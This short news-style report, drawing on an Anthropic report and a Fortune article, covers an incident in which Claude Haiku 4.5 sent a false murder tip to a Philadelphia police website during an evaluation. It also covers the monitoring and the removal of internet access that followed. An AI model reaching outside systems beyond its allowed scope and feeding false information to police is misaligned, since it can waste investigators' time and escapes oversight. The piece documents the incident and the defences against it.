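*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic's October 2026 report, describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a detective who believed it could have spent that time on a false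 lead.

Anthropic has since started using a classifier to do some of its monitoring while evaluations run. Anthropic says that if a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so agents in them can no longer send tips that a monitor would only find later.
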